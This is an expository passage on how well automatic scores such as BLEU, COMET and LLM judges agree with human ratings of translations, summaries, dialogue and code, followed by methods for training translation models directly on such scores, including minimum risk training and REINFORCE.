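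Reiter (2018), in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, gathered 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations from 34 papers. He treats BLEU like a surrogate endpoint in medicine, such as viral load in a trial of an AIDS drug, which is useful only if it reliably predicts how patients fare. He counts a correlation of at least 0.85 as high and one of 0.70 to 0.85 as medium, following a German standard for medical evidence. For translation, most system-level correlations were medium or high, but correlations for individual texts were poor.

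Even at system level, a high correlation between BLEU and human judgments in one year didn't guarantee a high one in another. For English–German news translation at WMT, the correlation was −0.43 in 2009, 0.83 in 2013, 0.22 in 2014 and 0.78 in 2016. WMT switched from rank correlation to Pearson's in 2014, but the figures varied just as much before the change. Reiter concludes that BLEU's agreement with people depends on details of the systems, texts and rating method, so it is hard to predict for a new case. He found only one paper that compared systems' BLEU scores with how well people could do a task using the text, and all its correlations were low or negative.

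Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues (2021), in *To Ship or Not to Ship*, counted how often a metric ranked a pair of translation systems in the same order as human raters, instead of computing correlations. On a large collection of human ratings from Microsoft, the learned metric COMET matched the human ranking in about 83% of pairs, and BLEU in about 75%. WMT's organizers put "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust" in the title of their 2022 results.

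### How BERTScore and COMET compare texts

The "neural metrics" in that title compare numerical representations of texts instead of strings. *BERTScore* works token by token. A pre-trained language network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and the words around it. Tokens with similar uses get similar vectors, so "examined" ends up closer to "saw" than to "banana". BERTScore compares every token in the candidate with every token in the reference, using the cosine of the angle between their vectors. With m reference tokens r and n candidate tokens c, it computes

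$$R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_{j} \cos(r_i, c_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_{i} \cos(r_i, c_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This is unigram precision and recall with partial credit. If "examined" has a similarity of 0.8 to "saw", it adds 0.8 to the total instead of 0. The network is not trained on human ratings of translations. *YiSi-1* uses the same idea but gives more weight to rarer words.

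COMET, by contrast, learns from human ratings. COMET-22, which WMT uses as a baseline, turns the original, the candidate and the reference into one vector each. A further network, trained to approximate ratings from earlier WMT evaluations, combines the three vectors into a score. COMETKiwi works in much the same way but without the reference. Because COMET learns from ratings, it can penalize an error heavily even if the error changes only a few words. But it was trained on older systems' output in certain languages, so it may score other text less accurately.

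### The surprise of 2025

Three years after WMT told people to stop using BLEU, its results did not fit that advice well. The table shows how closely each scorer agreed with human ratings across the 14 language pairs that had references, as reported by Lavie and colleagues. The number in brackets is the scorer's rank, and scorers share a rank if their results are too close to separate.

| Scorer | Type | System level | Segment level |
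|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM judge | 0.849 (1) | 0.489 (18) |
| TASER-Ref | LLM judge with reference | 0.846 (1) | 0.549 (5) |
| Claude 4 | LLM judge | 0.833 (2) | 0.352 (31) |
| YiSi-1 | Token vectors | 0.791 (4) | 0.558 (1) |
| chrF | Character overlap | 0.789 (4) | 0.554 (2) |
| BERTScore | Token vectors | 0.770 (6) | 0.553 (3) |
| BLEU | Word overlap | 0.770 (6) | 0.543 (6) |
| COMET-22 | Learned metric | 0.709 (9) | 0.539 (8) |
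| Control that sees only the original | Learned metric | 0.509 (19) | 0.193 (37) |

The system-level measure, *soft pairwise accuracy*, compares two significance tests for each pair of systems, one on their ratings and one on their automatic scores. Agreement for the pair is 1 minus the difference between the two p-values, so it is highest when the scores favor the same system as the ratings, with the same statistical confidence. The control can't distinguish good translations from bad, so its 0.509 is roughly chance level. COMETKiwi, one of the best reference-free metrics of 2022, reached only 0.526.

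The segment-level measure checks whether the scorer ranks two translations of the same passage as the rater did, with a tie as a possible answer. The control gives both translations the same score, so it always predicts a tie. Its 0.193 is presumably the share of pairs that raters tied. LLM judges may do badly here partly because they give many translations the same round number. The leading metrics differ only slightly, with YiSi-1 in first place 0.015 ahead of BLEU in sixth.

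The organizers called the segment-level result surprising. They noted that the 2025 texts were deliberately difficult, the passages were longer and fewer than in earlier years, and the languages and output quality varied more. They also tested possible explanations. Replacing soft pairwise accuracy with a plain count of correctly ordered pairs barely changed the system-level results, with BLEU going from 0.770 to 0.767. This also makes it less of a concern that the original measure averages BLEU over single sentences instead of pooling the counts.

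Some developers had tuned their systems to score well on learned metrics, which inflated their scores on those metrics. When the organizers kept only systems unlikely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's system-level agreement rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU's stayed at 0.769. So BLEU's system-level lead over COMET-22 came entirely from output that had probably been optimized for metrics like COMET. Few developers now tune their systems on BLEU, which helps keep it usable as a check.

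BLEU depends much more on good references than the LLM judges do. Raters ranked the human reference above every system in five language pairs, but in the middle in three others (for example, between ninth and eleventh of 19 for English–Russian). BLEU's system-level agreement with the raters was 0.15 lower in those three pairs than in the other five. The drop was about as large for chrF and YiSi-1, but only 0.03 for GPT-4.1.

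The choice of passages may also have helped chrF and similar metrics. To save effort, raters saw only the half of the texts that the systems had translated most differently, as measured by chrF. Character overlap can at least distinguish between the translations of such texts. This explanation is a conjecture, and the organizers say that the result needs further analysis.

A scorer can agree well with human ratings on average and still miss very bad translations. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each scorer identified disastrous translations, those rated below 10 out of 100, using the best single cut-off. They measured this by F1, which is high only if a scorer finds most of the disasters and wrongly flags few other translations. For Serbian, which some systems wrote in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, a second human rater reached 86%, Claude 4 reached 73% and BLEU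 only 18%. Overlap scores did well on wrong-language output in the ACES pairs, where they only had to rank it below a correct translation of the same sentence. A fixed cut-off is harder for them, probably because a free but accurate translation can also have a very low BLEU score.

### The results from 2026

WMT ran the task again in 2026, and this time the best LLM judges led at both the system and segment levels. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reproduces results for eight language directions from the organizers' report. The system-level measure is the same as in 2025, but the segment-level measure is new. It correlates the difference in scores between two translations of the same text with the difference in their ratings, so the size of a difference now counts as well as its direction.

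| Scorer | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (LLM judge) | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (LLM judge) | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| spBLEU | 0.885 | 0.566 |
| gemba-poly (LLM judge using Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.884 | 0.510 |
| COMET-22 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| BERTScore | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.724 | 0.426 |

*spBLEU* is BLEU computed on pieces of words, with one standard tokenizer for all languages. It is only 0.04 behind the best judge at system level but 0.17 behind at segment level, so a strong LLM judge helps much more when someone needs to know which of two translations of a passage is better.

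In the table in *Hy-MT3*, the judge built on Llama 3.3 70B, an older and weaker model, is behind chrF at both levels, although the paper states that all the LLM judges clearly beat metrics such as chrF. LLM judges therefore vary too much to be trusted as a group. BERTScore fell from third place at segment level in 2025 to near the bottom, which is also a reason not to choose a metric based on one year's results, although the measure and the languages changed too.

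### How large a difference people notice

A user comparing two systems by BLEU wants to know whether people would see a difference between them. Lavie and colleagues estimated this from the 2025 data. For each pair of systems, they tested whether the human ratings differed significantly. They then fitted a curve that gives the probability of a significant difference for each gap in the metric and cannot fall as the gap grows.

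| Metric | Gap for 80% confidence that people see a significant difference | Gap for 80% confidence that the metric's own difference is significant |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 3.0 | 0.87 |
| chrF | 2.8 | 0.66 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0041 |

The last column comes from bootstrap resampling. A gain of 1.5 BLEU would often pass such a test, yet it is only half the gap at which raters become likely to agree. Smaller gains may still be real improvements that a few hundred ratings can't detect.

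The thresholds are based on 14 language pairs combined, so they are only a rough guide for any one pair. *XQ-MEval* (2026) built artificial translations of controlled quality in several languages and found that nine metrics scored translations of similar quality differently depending on the language. A system's average score across many languages can therefore be misleading too.

### When the raters disagree

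All these tests rely on human ratings being correct, but people often disagree about translations. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured agreement among professional raters on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On WMT's 2023 data, agreement on quality scores was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for drawing even tentative conclusions. Raters found it especially hard to agree on minor errors, which matter more as systems improve, because good translations contain few major ones.

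*Hy-MT3* describes a similar experiment in which ten annotators, all with degrees in English, rated 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for each translation had a standard deviation of 15.6 points on average. Experts then revised the scores and averaged them to make a gold standard. When choosing between two translations of the same text, the annotators agreed with that standard 54.7% of the time on average, and the best annotator agreed 61.3% of the time.

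Noise in the ratings limits how well any metric can correlate with them. If half of the variation in ratings is noise, even a metric that measured quality perfectly would have an expected correlation of only √0.5, or about 0.71. A low segment-level correlation can therefore mean a poor metric, noisy ratings or both. Averaging several ratings per translation raises the limit, and comparing raters with one another gives a rough estimate of it.

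Correlations also fall when all the translations are about equally good. Wang, Arnoult and Kamran (2026), in *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, trained a reference-free COMET model on human error annotations and tested it on 4,806 translations from Chinese into English. The overall correlation with human scores was 0.47. It was 0.43 among the 1,304 worst translations, but only 0.02 among the 2,592 best, which made up more than half the set. Some of this drop is unavoidable, because there is little variation to predict within a narrow range. But today's developers mostly compare good translations with each other, so they should test a metric on that range and not rely on an overall correlation that comes mainly from detecting bad translations.

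### Summaries, conversation and code

BLEU matches human ratings less well outside translation. Reiter found poor correlations for natural language generation, which covers programs that turn data such as weather measurements into text. He found only six correlations for other kinds of system, and five were low. The high one came from a 2015 study of summarization by Graham.

ROUGE has a mixed record on summaries. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2021) compared ROUGE scores with expert ratings of summaries that 16 systems wrote for 100 news articles. It used Kendall's correlation, which is the share of system pairs that the scores and the experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. ROUGE-1 reached 0.53 for factual consistency with the article, 0.41 for relevance and 0.25 for coherence. Ignoring ties, 0.53 means that about 76% of pairs were in the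 same order, and 0.25 means about 63%. So shared words give some indication of whether a system's summaries are consistent with the article, but they are a poor guide to whether the sentences fit together.

Conversation is even harder to score, because good replies can have different meanings. If someone asks "are you coming tonight?", then "yes, see you at eight" and "sorry, I have to work" are both good answers. *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) compared volunteers' ratings of how appropriate replies were with scores from BLEU, ROUGE and other metrics. The scores correlated weakly with the ratings for casual Twitter conversations and hardly at all for technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system.

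Researchers can check program code by running it against tests, so they don't need to rely on ratings. Suppose a function should return the larger of two numbers and the reference is `return max(a, b)`. The wrong program `return min(a, b)` differs in one of seven tokens, and its BLEU is 0.64. The program `return a if a > b else b` is correct, but it shares no bigram with the reference, so its BLEU is 0.

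In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested whether BLEU could distinguish working programs from faulty ones. They picked four programming problems at random and compared the BLEU scores of generated solutions that passed the tests with those of solutions that failed. The two distributions overlapped so much that no cut-off would have separated them cleanly. A higher BLEU score was therefore not a reliable sign that a program worked, and the field moved to reporting the share of problems solved.

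Overlap can also distort research when it is used to decide which answers are correct. Researchers who build detectors for *hallucination*, the invention of false facts by a language model, need to know which answers are wrong. Many have counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L with a reference answer is high enough. With "Paris" as the reference, the answer "the capital of France is Paris" has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 1/6, so its ROUGE-L is 0.29. A cut-off of 0.3 would label this correct answer a hallucination because it is a full sentence.

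In *The Illusion of Progress*, Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025) re-tested published hallucination detectors, using an LLM judge instead of ROUGE to label answers because the judge agreed better with people. The measured performance of some detectors fell by as much as 45.9%. Simple rules based on answer length could rival elaborate detectors. If the labels penalize long answers, a detector can score well by learning to recognize length.

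### Combining a few ratings with many scores

A developer who can't afford many ratings doesn't have to choose between a small human evaluation and an automatic score. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, combine the two. People rate two systems' translations of a few sentences, and a metric scores those sentences along with many more that nobody has rated. The estimated difference in quality between the systems is

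$$\hat{\delta} = \bar{H} + \lambda\,(\bar{F}_{\text{unrated}} - \bar{F}_{\text{rated}})$$

Here H̄ is the average difference in human ratings, and the two F̄ terms are the average differences in the metric's scores on the unrated and rated sentences. Suppose people rate the first system 3 points higher on 100 sentences. Its metric score is 2 points higher on the same sentences, but only 1 point higher on 800 others. The first system seems to have done better on the rated sentences partly by chance, so with λ = 1 the estimate falls to 3 + (1 − 2) = 2 points.

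If the metric is biased towards the first system, the bias affects both F̄ terms equally on average and cancels out. The developer estimates λ, the weight given to the metric, from the rated sentences. If the metric's differences are unrelated to the human ones, λ is near zero and the human estimate stays almost unchanged.

When unrated sentences far outnumber rated ones, the method saves a fraction of about r² of the human ratings, where r is the correlation between the human and automatic differences on single sentences. A correlation of 0.3 saves about 9% of the ratings, and a correlation of 0.6 saves about 36%. Segment-level agreement therefore affects how many human ratings a developer needs, even for comparing whole systems.

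Gao and colleagues tested the method on six WMT datasets by repeatedly drawing small samples from sentences that people had already rated. When they used only scores from GEMBA, an LLM judge, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. These intervals were narrow because there were many scores, but they were often centred on the wrong value. The combined method's intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

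BLEU narrowed the intervals too, though much less than the learned metric MetricX. The method averages scores over sentences, so it needs BLEU scores for single sentences, not one pooled score for the test set. With very few rated sentences, the standard version of the significance test can give false positives. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test for this case, which is more reliable but less likely to detect a real difference.

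## How to turn an overlap score into a training objective

Neural networks learn in small steps. At each step, a program calculates how slightly changing each of the model's parameters would affect the training objective, then shifts the parameters in the direction that improves it. These rates of change form the *gradient*. BLEU has no useful gradient because it is calculated by counting matches in finished text.

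Suppose a model has written "the doctor" and gives "saw" a probability of 0.51 and "examined" 0.49. The program always picks the more probable token. If a small change in the parameters moves the probabilities to 0.52 and 0.48, the text stays the same and so does BLEU. If it moves them to 0.49 and 0.51, the word changes and BLEU jumps. BLEU is therefore flat almost everywhere as a function of the parameters, with sudden steps. Imitation avoids this problem because its objective is the probability of the reference's token, which changes smoothly.

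BLEU also pools its counts over a whole test set, while training needs a score for each output. A single sentence can have no 4-gram matches, which makes its BLEU score zero, so developers smooth the score. *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber, 2017) uses add-one smoothing and also adds one to the lengths in the brevity penalty.

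### Searching along a line

The statistical translation systems of the 2000s had so few parameters to tune that they didn't need gradients. They scored each candidate by a weighted sum of *features*, such as how common its phrase translations were and how natural its English was. The features were trained separately, so the developer only had to choose the weights. Och (2003), in *Minimum Error Rate Training in Statistical Machine Translation*, introduced a way to choose those weights directly by the evaluation score.

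Macherey, Och and colleagues (2008) explain the procedure in *Lattice-based Minimum Error Rate Training for Statistical Machine Translation*. The system translates a development set and keeps a list of its best candidates for each sentence. The program then varies one weight, γ, and holds the others fixed. (It can also vary several weights together in a fixed proportion.) Each candidate's total score is a straight line, a + bγ. The system outputs the candidate whose line is highest at a given γ, so its choice changes only where two lines cross.

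Suppose one sentence has candidates A, B and C with scores 5, 3 + γ and −1 + 2γ, and a second has D and E with scores 6 and 3 + γ. For the first sentence, A scores highest until γ = 2, then B until γ = 4, then C. For the second, D scores highest until γ = 3, then E. The BLEU scores below are invented.

| γ | Chosen candidates | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | A and D | 0.25 |
| 2 to 3 | B and D | 0.31 |
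| 3 to 4 | B and E | 0.28 |
| Above 4 | C and E | 0.22 |

The program needs four calculations to cover every possible value of γ, and it picks a value between 2 and 3. It can add up the match counts of the chosen candidates before computing BLEU, so it optimizes the pooled score and needs no smoothing.

The program then moves on to other weights. With the new weights, the system may produce translations that weren't on the lists, so it translates the development set again and adds any new ones. It repeats the cycle until the lists stop growing and the weights stop changing. Without the new translations, the weights could fit lists that no longer resemble the system's output.

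A list holds a tiny fraction of the translations a system could produce. Macherey and colleagues therefore search a *lattice*, a network of phrases in which every path is a translation. The number of paths grows exponentially, but they proved that the number of translations that can rank first along any one line is at most the number of links in the network, which keeps the exact search feasible.

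The method still finds only the best point along each line, which may not be the best combination of weights overall. It also relies on scores that are linear in a small number of weights. A neural network has millions of parameters or more, and its scores are not linear in them.

### Averaging over possible outputs

For neural networks, developers replace the score of the one chosen output with an average over all possible outputs, weighted by their probabilities:

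$$J(\theta) = \sum_{y} P_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Here x is the source sentence, y is a possible translation, r(y) is its reward, and θ is the model's parameters. Each translation's reward is fixed, but its probability changes smoothly with the parameters, and so does J. In the earlier example, raising the probability of "saw" from 0.51 to 0.52 changes J slightly even though the most probable text stays the same. The program never has to differentiate BLEU, so any score can serve as the reward.

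Suppose there are only three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Then J is 0.10 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.34. The model gets its probabilities from *logits*, one number z for each option, by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total. Working through the derivative gives a simple rule:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial z_i} = p_i\,(r_i - J)$$

| Output | Probability | Reward | Gradient on the logit | Probability after one step of size 1 |
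|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.07 | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.018 | 0.311 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.052 | 0.214 |

Outputs with above-average rewards become more probable, and the step raises J from 0.34 to 0.348. (In a real translation model the logits belong to single tokens, but the principle is the same.)

Under this rule, the gradient is proportional to the output's probability, so a perfect translation with a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.001 would get a gradient of only about 0.0007. J is highest when all the probability is on the output with the highest reward. If "saw" matches the reference and "examined" doesn't, a model that maximizes J never writes "examined".

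### Minimum risk training

A real model has too many possible outputs to average over. Nguyen and colleagues estimate about 10⁹⁴ for a 20-token sentence and a vocabulary of 50,000. *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2016) averages over a sample instead. "Risk" means expected loss, and the loss is negative smoothed sentence BLEU, so minimizing the risk maximizes the expected BLEU score.

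For each source sentence, the model writes up to 100 translations by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. The program removes duplicates and adds the reference. It then gives each translation in this set S a weight:

$$Q(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} P(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The training objective is the average reward under these weights. Its gradient makes a translation more probable if its reward is above the weighted average of the set, and less probable if it is below.

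The exponent α controls how strongly the model's probabilities affect the weight of each translation. Whole-sentence probabilities can differ enormously. If one translation is a million times more probable than another, α = 0.1 gives it about four times the weight, while α = 0.005 gives it only 7% more. Shen and colleagues found that 0.005 worked best for Chinese–English. A value of 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically, and 0.0001 also did worse.

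How many samples to use depends mainly on computing time. BLEU rose when Shen and colleagues increased the number from 25 to 100, but using 200 usually brought no significant improvement. With 100 samples, their computers processed 13,000 batches of sentences an hour, compared with 20,000 when training by imitation.

Shen and colleagues also tried other losses, including TER, an error rate that counts the edits needed to turn the output into the reference. Training on sentence-level TER gave a TER of 53.8 over the whole validation set, slightly worse than the 53.5 from training on sentence-level BLEU. They suggest this may be because training scores individual sentences, while testing scores a whole set.

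Including the reference ensures the set contains at least one good translation. But *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier evidence that including it can destabilize training. The reference may be very different from anything the model would write, so learning to produce it can make other outputs worse.

Choshen and colleagues also proved that this kind of sampling doesn't maximize J. Because the weights within the set must add up to one, a translation can gain weight only by taking it from others in the set, not from the many translations outside it. In their counterexample, the model has one adjustable number. J is highest when that number is 0.25, but minimum risk training with two samples settles at about 0.295. The expected reward there is 0.5605, only slightly below the maximum of 0.5625. The proof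 doesn't show that the method works badly in practice.

### The policy gradient

The *policy gradient* estimates the gradient of J correctly on average, even from a single sample. The derivation takes one line. Since the rewards don't depend on the parameters, only the probabilities need differentiating, and the gradient of log P is the gradient of P divided by P:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y r(y)\,\nabla P(y) = \sum_y P(y)\,r(y)\,\nabla \log P(y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(y)\,\nabla \log P(y)\,\big]$$

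The last expression is an average over the model's own outputs, so a program can sample one translation from the model, score it, and change the parameters in the direction r(y)∇log P(y). This algorithm is called REINFORCE. Each step is the same as an imitation step, except that the model's own output replaces the reference and the reward scales the step.

The update from a single sample is very noisy. In the example with three outputs, half of all samples are output 1, the worst one. Its reward of 0.2 is still positive, so the update makes it more probable. The average update over many samples is correct only because the better outputs get larger updates when they are sampled.

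A *baseline* b reduces this noise. The program subtracts it from the reward, so that it multiplies ∇log P(y) by r(y) − b. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, give the standard proof that this leaves the average update unchanged, provided that b doesn't depend on the sampled output:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,b\,\nabla \log P(y)\,\big] = b \sum_y \nabla P(y) = b\,\nabla \sum_y P(y) = b\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

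The table shows the updates to the three logits for each possible sample, with no baseline and with a baseline equal to the expected reward.

| Sampled output | Chance | Updates with no baseline | Updates with a baseline of 0.34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | +0.10, −0.06, −0.04 | −0.07, +0.042, +0.028 |
| 2 | 0.3 | −0.20, +0.28, −0.08 | −0.03, +0.042, −0.012 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −0.30, −0.18, +0.48 | −0.13, −0.078, +0.208 |
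| Average | | −0.07, +0.018, +0.052 | −0.07, +0.018, +0.052 |

Both averages equal the exact gradient. But with the baseline, sampling output 1 makes that output less probable, and the variance of the updates is about 11 times smaller.

The expected reward is unknown in practice, so developers have to estimate it. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) uses a running average of past rewards. This takes little compute, but it doesn't account for some sentences being harder than others. Another option is to sample several translations of the same sentence and subtract their mean reward from each one's reward, as the later algorithm GRPO does. Nguyen and colleagues instead train a second network to predict the final reward from the source and the part of the translation written so far. This needs only one sample per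 sentence, but the developer has another network to train.

*Self-critical training*, the method of Rennie and colleagues, gets its baseline from the model's own output. The model writes one caption by sampling and another by always taking the most probable word, as it would in use. The reward of the second caption is the baseline. Training makes the sampled caption more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. In the example, the most probable output has a reward of 0.2, which is then the baseline, so sampling that output causes no change. The variance is about a third of what it would be without a baseline, but still about three times as high as with a baseline of 0.34. The method requires one extra caption per image and no second network.

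### One reward for many words

A reward for a finished sentence doesn't show which words contributed to it, so basic REINFORCE pushes the probabilities of all its tokens in the same direction. *Reward shaping* instead gives each token a reward equal to the change in BLEU when that token is added to the text before it. These rewards add up to the final BLEU, and each token's update uses the sum of the rewards from that token onward.

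Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, tested reward shaping on three translation tasks. Their reward was a smoothed sentence BLEU multiplied by the length of the reference, which gives long sentences more influence, as pooled BLEU does. Shaping changed the final BLEU by at most 0.05 points. The method of generating training outputs mattered somewhat more, with random sampling scoring 0.16 to 0.28 points higher than *beam search*. Beam search keeps only the few most probable partial translations at each step, so it explores less. Rennie and colleagues tried baselines that differ from word to word and found no significant gain.

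A model with random parameters writes random tokens, so nearly all of its outputs get a reward of zero and it has little to learn from. Developers therefore train the model by imitation first and use the reward only to refine it.

MIXER, which Ranzato and colleagues proposed in 2015, makes this change gradually. The name stands for "mixed incremental cross-entropy reinforce", where cross-entropy is the loss used in imitation. After ordinary training, the model still imitates the beginning of each reference but writes the end itself and learns from the reward. This part grows during training until it covers the whole sentence. Rennie and colleagues lengthened it by one word per pass through the data, but later found that this schedule brought little or no benefit for captions and switched to reward training on whole sentences at once.

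### Google's recipe of 2016

Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, describe a complete recipe for a large system. They needed a sentence score without BLEU's problem of zeros, so they defined GLEU. To compute it, they count all n-grams of one to four tokens together instead of separately for each length. Precision is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the output, and recall is the number of matches divided by the number of n-grams in the reference. GLEU is the smaller of the two.

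For "the doctor saw a patient today", with the reference "the doctor saw the patient this morning", 7 n-grams match. The output has 18 n-grams and the reference has 22, so precision is 0.39 and recall is 0.32. GLEU is the lower of the two, 0.32, while unsmoothed BLEU would be 0. GLEU doesn't need a brevity penalty, since leaving words out lowers recall. But it rewards the same mistakes as BLEU. "The doctor saw no patient this morning" contradicts the reference, yet it has 12 matches and a GLEU of 0.55.

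The recipe has two stages. Google first trained the model by imitation until it stopped improving. It then maximized a mixture of two objectives:

$$0.017 \cdot \log P(y^{*} \mid x) \;+\; \sum_y P(y \mid x)\, r(y)$$

Here y\* is the reference and r is GLEU minus a baseline, the mean GLEU of 15 translations sampled from the model. The first term keeps training the model to imitate the reference, which makes training more stable. With the weight given to this term, making the reference e (about 2.7) times more probable improves the objective as much as raising the expected GLEU by 0.017. Training stopped when BLEU on a development set no longer rose.

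The refined model seems to have learned to translate the whole sentence. Google's beam search included two corrections, one for a bias towards short output and one for skipped parts of the source. Tuning these corrections raised the imitation model's BLEU score on the English–French development set from 30.3 to 31.4. After refinement, the score was 32.0 without the corrections and at most 32.2 with them. Wu, Schuster and colleagues explain that the model had already received less reward for omissions during training. Human raters, however, did not rate the refined model's translations higher, despite the gain in BLEU.

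A different score for grammar correction is also called GLEU. Sakaguchi, Post and Van Durme (2017), in *Grammatical Error Correction with Neural Reinforcement Learning*, use it as a reward. It is a version of BLEU that also looks at the uncorrected sentence. With H for the system's output, R for the reference, S for the uncorrected source and N for a number of n-grams (shared ones where it lists several texts), the precision for each length is

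$$p'_n = \frac{N(H,R) - \big[N(H,S) - N(H,S,R)\big]}{N(H)}$$

The bracketed term counts n-grams that the system copied from the source but that are not in the reference. If a system leaves "the doctor see the patient" unchanged and the reference has "sees", four of the five words match. Subtracting one for the uncorrected "see" lowers the unigram precision from 4/5 to 3/5. Google's GLEU does not use the source. Scores from the two metrics are not comparable, so a paper that reports GLEU needs to specify which one it uses.

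### Fractional n-gram counts

Another way to get a gradient is to change the score itself, replacing whole counts with expected ones. Suppose a model gives "doctor" a probability of 0.9 at position 2 and "saw" a probability of 0.6 at position 3. The bigram "doctor saw" then has an expected count of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 at those positions. Adding up such products over all positions gives its expected count in the whole output:

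$$\hat{c}(w_1 w_2) = \sum_t p_t(w_1)\, p_{t+1}(w_2)$$

The program clips this expected count at the bigram's count in the reference, then calculates the rest of the score as BLEU does. If the probability of "saw" rises to 0.61, the expected count rises to 0.549, so the score has a gradient. The program doesn't need to sample anything, so it avoids the noise of the policy gradient. Unlike imitation, this objective gives credit for a phrase in a different position, such as "this morning" at the start of the sentence.

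The result only approximates expected BLEU. Multiplying the probabilities is correct if the model chooses all its tokens independently, as some fast translation models do. But most models write from left to right, so the probability of "saw" depends on whether the previous word was "doctor". Clipping adds another error. If the reference has one "the", and the model writes "the" either twice or not at all with equal probability, the expected count is 1. The approximate score therefore gives full credit, but the average clipped count is 0.5. The approach also requires a differentiable formula, so it can't use people's ratings as the policy gradient can.

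### The case for training on a score

The simplest argument for all these methods is that they optimize the score developers use to test their models. Training by imitation treats every token that differs from the reference as equally wrong. Wu, Schuster and colleagues point out that it doesn't teach a model to favor a nearly correct translation over a terrible one, because the model sees neither during training. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey of the field, explains that the reward can be any measure of quality.

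The other main argument concerns *exposure bias*. In imitation training, the model only ever continues a translator's words. If it makes an early mistake in use, it must then continue a kind of text that was absent from its training, and it may make further mistakes. In reward training, the model continues its own output, including its mistakes.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer found some indirect evidence of this benefit. A wider beam search finds translations to which the model assigns higher probability, but it often makes the output worse, which some researchers attribute to exposure bias. When Kiegeland and Kreutzer widened the beam from 5 to 50, their imitation model lost 0.24 BLEU before minimum risk training and 0.05 after it. These differences are small, but the reward-trained models also lost less than the imitation model when they were moved to a new kind of text.

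### Does the model learn from the reward?

Even with a baseline, the estimated gradients are noisy, and Wu, Tian and colleagues describe such training as highly unstable and inefficient. Choshen and colleagues suspect that much of the improvement comes from the model assigning higher probability to outputs it already rated as likely, and not from the reward.

A model trained by sampling outputs and scoring them can learn only from the outputs it samples. A trained translation model usually puts most of its probability on a few tokens. If the best token is far down the list, the model will hardly ever sample it, while tokens near the top get rewarded for being partly right.

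To see how long learning would take, they simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation model. The correct token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens that were most probable at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. After 100,000 steps of REINFORCE, the correct token became the most probable only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose even after a million steps, roughly the number in real training. When their actual translation model's top choice was wrong, the correct token was in fourth place or lower about half the time.

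They then ran REINFORCE on a German–English system, once with a reward based on BLEU and once with a reward of 1 for every output. BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with the BLEU-based reward and to 30.72 with the constant reward.

A constant reward contains no information, and its average update is zero. But if the top token has a probability of 0.9, nine samples in ten raise its logit by 0.1, and the tenth lowers it by 0.9. Each exact context appears only a few times in training, so in most contexts only the increases occur. Choshen and colleagues call the resulting concentration of probability the *peakiness effect*, and cite earlier work in which sharpening a model's probabilities was enough to improve its text. They add that if reward training only reorders the top few candidates, reranking finished candidates could achieve the same result more easily.

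Kiegeland and Kreutzer repeated the test under more varied conditions. They used rewards to train two German–English models on IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks. One model had already learned from the same talks by imitation, while the other had learned from WMT's 2015 data, so the talks were new to it. The table gives BLEU on held-out talks, with a beam size of 5.

| Training | Model that knew the talks | Model new to the talks |
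|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original imitation | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE, BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, with a running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

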